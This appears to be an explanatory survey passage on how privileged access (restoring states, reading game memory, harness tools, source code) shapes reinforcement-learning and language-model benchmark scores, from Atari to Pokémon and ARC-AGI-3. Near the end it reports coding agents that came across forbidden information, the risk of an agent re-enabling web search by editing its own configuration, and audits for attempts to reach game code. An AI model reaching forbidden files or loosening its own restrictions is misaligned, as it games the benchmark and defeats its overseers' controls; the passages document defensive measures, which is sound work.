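Restarting from a well-chosen distribution does not solve this problem either. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, Li (2026) shows that some problems still take a number of episodes exponential in the episode length *H*, even when the restarts cover everything any policy could visit to within a factor of four and the learner's candidate policies include the best one. In Li's construction, the candidate policies are fixed sequences of binary choices, and observations practically never repeat, so the learner can learn only from rewards. Episodes from the normal start earn a reward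 only if the first *H*/2 choices are all correct. Restarts in the second half earn 1/2 or 0 equally often, whatever the learner does. Restarts in the first half depart from that pattern only if every remaining choice that matters is correct, including those in the second half. Wherever it starts, the learner has to guess about *H*/2 choices at once, which for a 40-step episode means about a million combinations.

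This rules out working backwards from the end, as Salimans and Chen did, because the learner learns nothing from restarts near the end in this problem. Li also shows that under a stricter coverage condition, where restarts cover every state that could follow any single action, the exponent grows with √*H* instead of *H*. Li says that GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI language model, obtained these results with help from two people, and the preprint omits some formal steps of the lower-bound proofs, so the results need independent checking more than the older theorems do.

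Combining the two kinds of access can work when neither is enough alone. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that restores visited states and restarts from a distribution that meets the stricter condition. It learns efficiently from a set of policies when a small number of hidden states produce all the observations.

The table gives the worst-case number of samples for several kinds of prior knowledge.

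| What the learner knows | Episodes only | Local access | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values are weighted sums of known features | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| The same, and the best action is better by a fixed margin | Exponential | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| The optimal value function is in a known set, and coverability is low | Conjectured not to be polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
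| The best policy is in a known set, and coverability is low | Not polynomial | Not polynomial | Not polynomial |

The benefit of restoring states ranges from nothing to an exponential factor, depending on what else the learner has. So no fixed discount could convert a score obtained with restored states into the score the same method would have got without them.

### Wider starting states

An experiment that changed only the starting states would directly measure how much they matter on ordinary benchmarks, which worst-case theorems don't show. Irpan cites work by Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers train virtual robots to walk and run. By his account, training from a wider range of starting states improved results more than almost any change to the learning algorithm or the network.

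Irpan gives no figures, and the comparison differs from Go-Explore's case in two ways. The researchers chose the wider starting states, so the operation was closer to state setting than to restoring. In the usual MuJoCo tasks, the robot receives some reward at nearly every step, so finding the first reward is not the main difficulty. The result still supports his argument that changing the starting states can affect results more than the differences between algorithms that a benchmark is supposed to measure.

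Another example from Kakade and Langford suggests why starting states matter even when rewards are frequent. An agent moves between two states and learns by making small adjustments to its policy. At first, it spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, the fraction of time it spends in the second falls as low as one in ten million. It then gets almost no practice there, and its average reward stays flat for a very long time, although a better policy exists. Restarting the agent in the second state would give it that practice. A virtual robot that always starts upright may have a similar problem, because it seldom practises recovering from unusual positions.

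Go-Explore's robustification phase became more reliable with ten demonstrations instead of one, though this comparison is less controlled. The extra demonstrations widened the range of starting states, but they also gave the network more routes and target scores to learn from.

### Restarting a language model in mid-answer

Restoring a state takes almost no work when the environment consists of text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action adds the next token. To return to an earlier state, the program feeds the partial text back into the model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) points out that local access is therefore not an extra assumption in this setting.

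*VinePPO* (2024) restores states to train models on mathematical reasoning. The model receives a reward for a correct final answer, and the training program must determine which steps of the solution to credit. PPO normally uses a separate value network to estimate how good each partial solution is. In the *VinePPO* experiments, this network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps.

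The *VinePPO* method restarts generation from a partial solution several times and averages the rewards. If eight of ten continuations after the third step reach the right answer, but only three of ten do after the fourth, the fourth step was probably a mistake. With ten continuations, each estimate has a standard error of up to 0.16, so detecting small differences between steps takes more samples. On several mathematical reasoning tasks, the method consistently beat both PPO and simpler methods that do not assign credit to individual steps.

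The restarts happen only in training, and the finished model can answer from the prompt alone. Any competing method could also restart from partial text, so the comparison avoids a problem that Go-Explore had with RND. However, the methods differ in how much computation they use. Generating ten continuations at each of eight intermediate points requires 80 continuations per solution. A fair comparison has to count this extra text, just as a fair comparison of Atari methods has to count frames.

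### Software that is hard to save

Language-model agents that edit files and run programs usually work in a container, an isolated copy of a software system. The state to restore then includes files and running processes as well as the conversation, so feeding the earlier text back into the model isn't enough. For example, it won't bring back a file the agent deleted. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) deals with environments of this kind, where a program can't readily save the complete state and load it again.

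An ordinary tree search would try several actions from the same state and compare the results. The paper's one-step lookahead replaces the trials with predictions. At each step, the agent's model proposes *K* candidate actions. A second model, the critic, estimates how well the task would go after each one, and the agent carries out only the action with the highest estimate:

chosen action = the candidate *a* with the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

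The agent does this at test time. It needs more computation per step than an agent that takes the first action it considers, but it never has to undo an action, so it has no privileged access to the environment.

In the ten-step corridor, an agent with this method would carry out at most ten actions, while restoring states takes 40. But if the right action is always among the candidates and the critic picks it 90% of the time, the agent reaches the end in only 35% of episodes (0.9¹⁰). To succeed in 90% of episodes, the critic would have to be right about 99% of the time at each step. A program that restores states can work with a much less accurate critic, because it checks whether each action worked before continuing.

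## Is reading the game's memory a different matter?

Restoring a state lets a program retry a situation, while reading the game's memory gives it facts about that situation, some of which no player can see. A score supports different conclusions depending on whether the agent reads the memory while it plays, only the training program reads it, or researchers read it only to measure what the agent has learned.

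### What the 128 bytes contain

Bellemare and colleagues explain that an Atari game has to keep its whole internal state in the console's memory, including object positions, timers and health counters. A few cartridges carried extra memory. The game draws the screen from this state, so the memory can hold information missing from the current frame, such as the enemy shots that Space Invaders shows only on every second frame. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) gave their agents the memory from only one frame in four, and knew of no critical information that this left out.

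The drawback is that the bytes have no labels and no spatial layout. Objects that are close together in the game are close together on the screen, and the networks researchers usually use for images detect patterns in small patches. In memory, the positions of Joe and the skull are a few numbers among 128 bytes, and the agent has to discover which ones they are and how they relate. Individual bits are even harder to learn from, because an object that moves by one pixel can change all eight bits of its position, as when 127 (01111111 in binary) becomes 128 (10000000).

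### Agents that play from memory

One of the five learning agents in the first ALE experiments read the game's memory instead of the screen. All five estimated the value of an action as a weighted sum of features. The memory agent's features were the 1,024 bits of memory and every pair of those bits, about 525,000 features in total. The strongest screen agent, BASS, divided the picture into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which of eight colours appeared in each tile, along with every pair of these tile-colour observations.

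The memory agent had the best score in 8 of 55 games, and BASS in 17. The memory agent was significantly better than BASS in 20 games and significantly worse in 29. It won in Boxing (44 to 16) and lost in Zaxxon (304 to 2,069). Bellemare and colleagues found this result surprising and suggested that the screen has a structure that is hard to extract from the memory bits.

A neural network can combine the bytes in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Sygnowski and Michalewski therefore trained networks on the 128 bytes with DQN's learning algorithm, and compared them with an early version of DQN that plays from the screen. The table shows the scores of their larger memory network, which has four hidden layers, next to the early DQN's 2013 scores for the same games.

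| Game | Screen, weighted sum (BASS) | Memory, weighted sum | Screen, DQN | Memory, DQN's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5.2 | 4.0 | 213 | 178 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 594 | 1,808 | 2,680 |
| Bowling | 44 | 29 | 54 | 66 |

In Breakout, the choice of learner affected the score far more than the choice of input. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network raised the memory agent's score from 4 to 178, and then switching the input from memory to the screen added 35 points.

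The memory network's lead in Seaquest is less certain than it looks. Sygnowski and Michalewski tested each network repeatedly during training and reported its best result. This favours networks whose scores fluctuate, and the memory networks' scores fluctuated most. When the researchers retested the best Breakout networks with new random seeds, all the scores fell by about 30%.

They also tried two networks that received both the screen and the memory. The higher of the two networks' scores was 144 in Breakout and 1,700 in Seaquest, both below what DQN achieved from the screen alone. The memory-only agents also didn't learn to use the counters for oxygen and rescued divers in Seaquest. Giving an agent more information therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the agent still has to learn which parts of it matter.

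If an agent reads the game's memory during the test, its score can support a claim about choosing actions when the facts are available as numbers, but not a claim about learning to play from what a player sees. This is true even if the agent scores lower than one that plays from the screen.

### Planners that switched to the screen

The planner IW(1) used the bytes of the game's memory to decide which states were new enough to keep. In *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018) objected that humans have no access to this information, and gave the planner features of the screen instead. One type of feature records that a colour appears in a tile of the screen. Another records that two colours appear at a certain distance and direction from each other, either on the same screen or on two successive ones. The planner then had 20.6 million features, compared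 with 32,768 combinations of byte and value.

Of the 51 games with scores from both versions of IW(1), the memory version did better in 38 and the screen version, with 32 seconds per decision, did better in 12. Both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The two versions also differed in their time limits and in how often they chose an action, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reading memory. Bandres and colleagues did better with a planner that makes repeated runs from the current state instead of searching breadth-first. A variant that also heavily penalizes losing a life averaged 1,620 points on Montezuma's Revenge. They considered the penalty fair in comparisons with humans but less fair in comparisons with learning agents.

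Bandres and colleagues argued that their scores were comparable with those of humans and learning methods because all used the same visual input. This is only partly right, because the planner still tried out moves in the emulator before choosing one. To save time, they assumed that the emulator kept copies of the states reached during the search and hid them from the planner. A rule against reading memory would therefore not have stopped the planner from using saved states. Later work, including *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations* (2020), followed them in planning from the screen.

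### Information that only the training program reads

An agent can also benefit from the simulator's internal data without receiving it. Many learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Only the actor is needed after training. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gave the critic the full state of a simulated robot and its surroundings, but gave the actor only camera images. This improved performance significantly, and the trained policies could perform more complex tasks on real robots. A real robot has no simulator state to read, so the transfer is good evidence that the trained policy works from images.

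The critic helps through a signal that measures whether things went better than expected:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward for the latest action, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s′*) are the critic's estimates before and after it, and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, training makes the action more likely.

Training with a critic that receives only the simulator state can go wrong when the actor can't see everything. Suppose a coin is in one of two drawers, and a robot may open only one. If the robot peeks into a drawer first, its chance of choosing correctly rises from one half to certainty. But the coin hasn't moved, so the critic gives the same estimate before and after the peek, and the robot gets no credit for looking.

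*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that the 2017 experiments did not test this difficulty, because each camera image showed practically the whole workspace. The usual remedy is to give the critic both the simulator state and the history of what the actor has observed. In the drawer example, the history changes when the robot looks, so the critic can raise its estimate. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) uses this remedy for simulated drones that chase or evade each other using vision. (The "memory" in its title is the policy's record of past observations.)

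Another approach is to train a privileged agent first and use it as a teacher. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning by Cheating* for driving in CARLA, a city traffic simulator. Their first agent received the true layout of the streets and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It then taught a second agent to drive from camera images. This student was the first agent to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark, and it committed about a tenth as many infractions as the best earlier systems. Chen and colleagues said openly that the teacher "cheats" and reported the student's benchmark results.

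Research on CARLA commonly distinguishes agents with privileged access from those without it. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one group that reads the states of traffic lights and the true motion of other road users, often to generate demonstrations, and another that must rely on sensors. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) describes a similar method for Atari, in which a network learns to predict how each action changes the game's memory, and what it learns then helps a second network that works from the screen.

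Scores from such methods support the claim that the finished agent can act on ordinary observations. They don't show that the agent could have learned without the privileged data, and the same limit applied to Guo and colleagues' network, which was taught by a planner. This may not matter to a researcher who has a traffic simulator, but it does to someone who wants a robot to learn in an unfamiliar building, where nobody can supply the true position of everything.

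### Memory as a measuring instrument

Researchers can also read the memory to find out what a network has learned from the screen. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) introduced the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, which identifies the bytes that hold facts such as an object's position, the clock or the current room, and uses them to label every frame automatically.

To test a network, researchers show it a frame and record its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the frame. They then train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact such as the room number from that list. They measure the probe's accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 if the probe finds every case without false alarms. A high score shows that the representation contains the fact in an easily readable form, but not that an agent would use the fact when choosing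 actions.

Reading the game's memory to get labels for a probe gives the network no advantage, as long as the labels go only to the probe. This is like marking an exam with an answer key the student never sees.

### Game data in place of pixels

Developers of agents for larger games have often replaced the screen with structured data, such as a list of units with their positions and health. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, used this kind of data. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that OpenAI did this because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required several times as much computation.

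OpenAI limited the data to what a human player could find out, but acknowledged that the program received all of it at every step, while a human has to click through menus to see some of it. The first reason for using game data is a good one if the claim is about strategy. But a player who always knows the condition of every visible unit can also react faster, so the victory does not show how much of the program's advantage came from better planning and how much from better access to information. The second reason explains OpenAI's choice but doesn't affect what the result proves.

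DeepMind's AlphaStar faced this objection. In December 2018, it beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II by five games to nil each, in matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019. It read the properties of all visible units directly, while its opponents had to move a camera around the map. Critics said that this view, together with bursts of very fast and precise commands, gave it an unfair advantage. After those matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to choose where to point the camera, and a prototype lost an exhibition game to one of the same players. One game with a new prototype is weak evidence of how much the wider view had helped. The version that DeepMind published later that year had a camera view and stricter limits on its rate of action, but it still received units as data instead of pixels. DeepMind had therefore accepted part of the criticism,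 since it restricted when the agent received information but not the form of that information.

### Language models that play Pokémon

In 2025, the same question arose for language models, when developers began to stream the models' attempts to finish Pokémon games from the 1990s. A language model needs a support program, usually called a harness, to operate an emulator. The harness describes the situation to the model and turns its answers into button presses. Most harnesses read the game's memory.

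David Hershey of Anthropic created Claude Plays Pokémon. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post from July 2026, his published starter code sends the model a screenshot and facts from the game's memory, including the player's coordinates, money, badges and team, and the text of any dialogue. The streamed version had more tools, including one that walked to a chosen spot. A change log that Joshua Levine quotes shows how much such a tool can contribute. For Claude Opus 4.5, the developers made the tool's routes avoid floor tiles that spin or teleport the player, because the model could not have known to avoid them.

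An independent developer built Gemini Plays Pokémon. By his own account in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his program gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, along with the player's position, team and map details from the game's memory. It also kept a text map of the areas the model had explored. Other copies of Gemini planned routes, solved boulder puzzles and criticised the main model's play. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, says that the data from memory was meant to be enough to play the game. Gemini needed this help because it struggled with the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, according to a passage from the report that appears in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025).

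Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, while Claude was still stuck in Pokémon Red. The developer asked viewers not to treat this as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information. He had also improved the program during that first run, and once told Gemini that it had to speak to a certain character twice to get a key. He denied that the map was cheating, arguing that human players build maps in their heads and current models could not. That is a reasonable defence of using the map to get a model through the game, but a weaker defence of the result as a measurement, because keeping track of places is one of the abilities a long game tests.

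Comparisons are sounder when several models use the same program. Google ran different Gemini models in the Gemini harness and found that the choice of model had a strong effect. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic code, found that performance also depended heavily on the tools. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark with a common interface for several video games, gave each model a text description of Pokémon Red. Averaged over three trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. When the models also received the screen image, Gemini's score stayed the same and GPT-4o's rose to 41.7, which is within the variation between trials. The ranking is therefore useful for comparing how well models play from a text description, but it hardly tests their vision.

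Even Claude's own runs are hard to compare with each other. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. For that run, Hershey had added tools for enlarging part of the screen and storing screenshots, and the model could enter longer button sequences in one step. Earlier aids were gone, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. A commenter on the post suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, despite taking fewer steps. Gemini's developer meanwhile weakened his program. With help comparable to Claude's, Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue about two months earlier, according to the same post, though it could still write its own route-finding code.

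Information from the harness did not always help. Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor, which the harness had marked with a small label.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. If that description is accurate, the objection about reading memory does not apply to this run. But Anthropic did not publish the code or the number of steps or attempts, so outsiders could not check the conditions.

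The blogger behind the July post tried to reproduce the result with his own, stricter program. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and the game kept running while it processed them. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The blogger stopped the run at 2,000 turns and concluded that finishing the game would only take a larger budget. One run to the first badge is too little evidence for that conclusion, since earlier models had got stuck for months in the later dungeons.

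He also examined nine open-source programs of this kind and found that only one showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some were described as using only the screen but read coordinates from memory every turn, and one never sent the model a picture. A reader therefore can't rely on the words "vision only" without checking what the program sends to the model.

| Run | Game data that the model received | Other help | Result |
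|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue | Position, team and map details | Text map, route and puzzle helpers, critic | Finished, May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Pokémon Red | Walkable tiles, marked on the screen | Enlarging and storing screenshots | Finished, May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed (Anthropic) | None, according to Anthropic | Not published | Finished, announced June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed (independent) | None | Notes and summaries by the model | First badge, July 2026 |

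Sending a model only screenshots doesn't prevent it from using what it read about the game in training. In the independent run, the instructions told Fable 5 not to rely on its memories of Pokémon. But 141 turns before the game gave it a parcel to deliver, it had written down which town to visit and whom to talk to. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested this kind of knowledge by asking models questions about two official Pokémon games and two fan-made ones. Every model did substantially better on the official games, which have far more written about them. A screenshot-only run on a fan-made game would better test whether a model can figure out the game on its own.

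## How do other benchmarks say what access is allowed?

The developers of each Pokémon run decided for themselves what their model could see, but competition organisers have to decide this in advance. Some run separate contests for planners and learners, some retrain every entry on their own machines, and some keep the simulator where entrants cannot access it.

### Separate tracks for planners and learners

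In the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), entrants write a single agent to play several two-dimensional arcade games. The planning track opened in 2014, and a learning track ran in 2017 and 2018, according to *General Video Game AI* (2018), a survey of the competition.

In the planning track, the agent gets a forward model, a function that takes a game state and an action and returns a next state. According to *Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (2020), the agent also receives the score, the time step and its character's position, resources and health. It can therefore try out sequences of actions from the current state before choosing an action, much as UCT did in the Atari emulator, but it has to choose in real time, at every frame.

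According to *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018), the learning track provides no forward model, so an agent has to learn by trial and error. The agent receives a screenshot and has five minutes to learn the first three levels of each game. The organisers typically withhold the files that define a game's rules and levels, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018).

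This rule needs little enforcement, because a learning agent has no forward model to call. It restricts only the running agent, so a developer could still use the planning track's forward model during development to find out which learning methods suit such games.

The survey's results for the 2018 learning track also include OLETS, a planning agent, and the survey states that OLETS had access to the forward model. A sample agent based on DQN beat OLETS on one level of one game. This is weak evidence about the two methods, but readers know that OLETS had the advantage.

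### Retraining every entry

The MineRL competition asked entrants to write a program that learns to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, using over 60 million recorded state-action pairs from human play. Entrants submitted their learning code in a container. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) explains that the organisers then trained each program from scratch for four days on hardware they had specified, using a held-back version of the game and the data. They ranked the entries by how well the trained agents performed.

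A network trained at home, with or without restored states, therefore didn't help in the final ranking. Entrants practised on versions with different textures and shading, which discouraged rules tied to exact colours. Go-Explore's method of finding Joe by one shade of red, for example, might have failed on a new version. Retraining doesn't remove everything an entrant learned in private, because the code can contain settings that worked well in earlier experiments.

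The 2020 competition also limited how many samples a program could take from the environment, according to *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021). Such a limit makes a save function more useful. With a limit of 100 actions in the ten-step corridor, a program would almost always reach the end by restoring states but rarely by replay. A sample limit is therefore fair only if all entrants have the same access to saved states.

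No team obtained a diamond in the 2019 MineRL competition. In their *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the organisers promised clearer rules and more demonstrations of how to take part, to attract more entrants. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) reports that they changed the rules for 2020.

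### Atari rules after Go-Explore

Nobody runs the Atari benchmark as a competition, so its rules bind only the researchers who adopt them. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed SABER, a stricter set of rules that extends the 2017 protocol. They required the same settings in training and testing because they considered this closer to realistic tasks, and so rejected the Go-Explore team's proposal for a version with randomness only in testing.

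SABER keeps the 2017 protocol's sticky actions and requires all 18 joystick actions. It does not allow the training program to use information about lost lives. An episode can last up to 100 hours but ends early if the agent goes five minutes without a reward. Every episode starts in the same state, with a varying random seed.

The last requirement goes further than the 2017 protocol. SABER's list of settings does not include saving and restoring states, but a program that begins training episodes in the middle of a game does not use the same starting state. Read literally, SABER therefore rules out both phases of Go-Explore. Toromanoff and colleagues may not have intended this, because their comment on Go-Explore mentions only the missing randomness.

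The software itself is more permissive. Farama's current ALE, including its Python interface for Gymnasium (the successor to OpenAI's Gym), turns sticky actions on by default but still lets users save and restore states. Users can also turn sticky actions off with one setting, and readers can't tell from the score alone that they did.

*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared the published settings of four well-known agents, DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, with its own defaults. The published settings had no sticky actions and ended an episode when the agent lost a life. Dopamine's defaults reverse both choices. In Seaquest, C51 was far ahead under the published settings, while IQN led under Dopamine's defaults. The two sets of settings also differ in how often the agents explore at random, so sticky actions may not be the main reason for the change. But a reader who combined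 scores from both sets could easily have ranked these agents wrongly.

### Reading the source code of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation, released in March 2026. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action. The game never explains its rules or its goal, so working them out is most of the task. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the score for a completed level is

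level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful human needed and *a* is the number that the agent took, with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%.

Some of the games have an undo button that returns the player to the previous state. This is a limited form of restoring, but humans and programs have it on the same terms, and each press counts as an action. The games are also deterministic, so a player can restart a level and repeat a route that worked. The repeated moves count as actions too, so practising lowers the score.

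Calculations that don't change the game don't count against an agent's score. An agent with its own copy of a game could therefore search for the best route in the copy and play only that route in the scored game. It could also read the source code to find out how to win. Copies of the 25 public games are easy to get, because ARC Prize provides software that downloads a game's source code to the user's machine the first time they play it. The software can run any number of copies at about 2,000 frames a second.

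The foundation deals with this mainly by keeping other games private. Its official leaderboard never includes scores on public games. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of those games by replaying human moves. For verified results, it runs the test itself on 55 "semi-private" games, which have no published source code. By default, the model has no tools, so it cannot open files.

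Under ARC Prize's official testing policy, no test-taker should benefit from additional information, strategy or answers, but no clause mentions reading a game's source code. The foundation can remove the scores of anyone who targets the private games or manipulates results, and bar them from future tests. Developers are free to study the public games, whose code is open source.

To check for overfitting, the policy also requires a submission's scores on the public and semi-private games to be within 15 percentage points of each other. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, and the foundation's documents conflict on this. Its April paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while the testing policy describes the semi-private games as easier.

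Entrants in the ARC Prize Foundation's contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, must use a restricted mode. The foundation's *Competition Mode* lists the limits. An agent can reach the games only through the foundation's interface and can open each game only once, so it cannot practise on one copy before playing another for the score. It can restart a level but not a whole game, and it cannot see its score during the run. Every game counts towards the result, even those the agent doesn't play. For the leaderboard, Kaggle runs the entrant's code again on hidden games.

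The table compares these limits.

| Benchmark | Limits in training | Limits in testing | How organisers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVGAI, planning | No training phase | Forward model allowed, limited time per move | Software supplies the model |
| GVGAI, learning | No forward model, five minutes on three levels | No forward model | Software leaves the model out |
| MineRL 2020 | Limited samples, four days, fixed hardware | Held-back version of the game | Organisers retrain each entry |
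| SABER | Sticky actions, same starting state, no information about lives | Same as in training | No central check |
| ARC-AGI-3, verified | No targeting of the private games | Private games, no tools by default | Foundation runs the test |
| ARC-AGI-3, Kaggle | Public games can be copied and studied | Each hidden game opened once, level restarts only | Software enforces the limits |

### Public games and coding agents

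Researchers who test on the public games are responsible for keeping their agents away from the source code. This is difficult if the agent can write and run programs, because it can also search the disk. The ARC Prize Foundation lists such results on a separate community leaderboard. Entries must be general purpose and reproducible, but the foundation warns in *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it cannot verify self-reported scores.

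*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) runs its agent in an isolated container without general internet access, and removes the game's real name and every reference to ARC. It adopted these restrictions after earlier agents came across information they were not meant to have. Hiding the names also makes it harder for a model to recall a public game from its training data. The paper notes a remaining risk that the agent could edit its own configuration and switch web search back on.

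*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) forbids its agents to use the internet, see a game's source or identity, or access other runs, other games or earlier solutions. The operating system blocks forbidden files, and the researchers also checked the agents' behavior by scanning all 25 running games every half hour, 18 times in total. They found no agent that had obtained source code. They did find log files that the agents could have read, but none had tried to.

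*Kepler* (2026) describes a system that relies more on detection. After an incident, the developers put the game code outside the agent's workspace, and an audit flags any recorded attempt to reach it. Kepler also separates exploring from scoring, as Go-Explore did. The agent first works out a solution, and an ordinary program then plays the scored attempt without a model. The released version scored 95.97 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score counts only the final attempt, it leaves out the actions the agent took to learn the game, which the foundation's own scoring is meant to include.

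### One model under two conditions

The same GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the foundation's own harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the low score to how that harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation, the score rose to 38.3%.

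In April, the foundation planned to publish official scores without any special harness, because a future general intelligence should not need one. In September, it tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published both results. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

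These were the best results under each condition, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. The Provider Adapter was ahead at all six settings, by 36 to 81 percentage points. Each score comes from a single run, but a gap this large and consistent is unlikely to be chance.

Neither harness gave Astra access to a game's internals, so it could not save a state, read hidden variables or open the source code. The harnesses differed in how much of its own earlier thinking Astra could use. The gap between them is therefore evidence about memory and context management, not about how much privileged access to the simulator would help.

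Unlike the researchers who compared Go-Explore with RND, the foundation changed only the harness, so readers can see how much it affected the score. Many people still compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

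The foundation also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote its own route-finding program and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra had built the simulator it searched in from its own observations, so this was not privileged access either. The foundation still attributes the result to the model and its tools together, because the foundation's human testers did not have those tools.

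### What a benchmark claim has to state

Two scores are comparable only if readers know the conditions behind each of them. A published claim should therefore state:

- **Operations used.** Whether the method only took steps and ordinary resets, or also used replay, restoring, state setting, the game's memory or its source code. If it restored states, whether the saved copies included the random number generator.
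- **Phase.** Whether it used each operation in training, in testing or in both, and whether the agent or the training program used it.
- **The baseline's access.** Whether the method it is compared with could do the same things.
- **Simulated steps.** Whether the total is in frames or actions, and whether it includes exploration, failed runs and steps in private copies of the game. If restoring skipped some steps, roughly how many.
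- **Changes to the environment.** Randomness, time limits, available actions, the rule for ending an episode, and any corrections to the software.

Authors can often say in one sentence what access an agent had. In *Continual Harness*, Karten reports 20.54% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, against 8.25% for a baseline using the same model. He states that neither agent had access to the rules, source code, scoring method or environment files.

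Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow, which combines DQN with six improvements, under the 2017 protocol. They scaled the scores for each game so that random play was 0% and the human world record was 100%.

| Item | Rainbow as first published | Rainbow tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used | Steps, ordinary resets, and a signal when the agent lost a life | Steps and ordinary resets |
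| Phase | Life signal in training only | No life signal |
| Baseline's access | DQN also used the life signal and had no sticky actions | World-record holders could play for hours |
| Simulated steps | 200 million training frames | 200 million training frames |
| Changes to the environment | No sticky actions, only the useful joystick actions, 30-minute limit | Sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions, 30-minute limit |
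| Median score | 4.20% | 2.61% |

Rainbow's median score fell by 38%, or 1.59 percentage points, under the stricter rules, even though Rainbow never restored a state. That drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. If a researcher compared a new agent's score under the stricter rules with Rainbow's original score, the comparison could hide almost all of an improvement as large as Rainbow's over DQN.

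The human baseline has a similar problem, because players set the world records over several hours, while Rainbow had to stop after 30 minutes. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed that limit, Rainbow's median score rose from 2.61% to 2.83%, so the time limit explains little of the gap between Rainbow and the record holders.

The size of the drop is less certain than it appears from the two medians. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow only once on most games and five times on 14, because training on the full set takes about a year on one graphics processor. They also changed the randomness, the life signal and the set of actions together, so their result doesn't show how much each change mattered.

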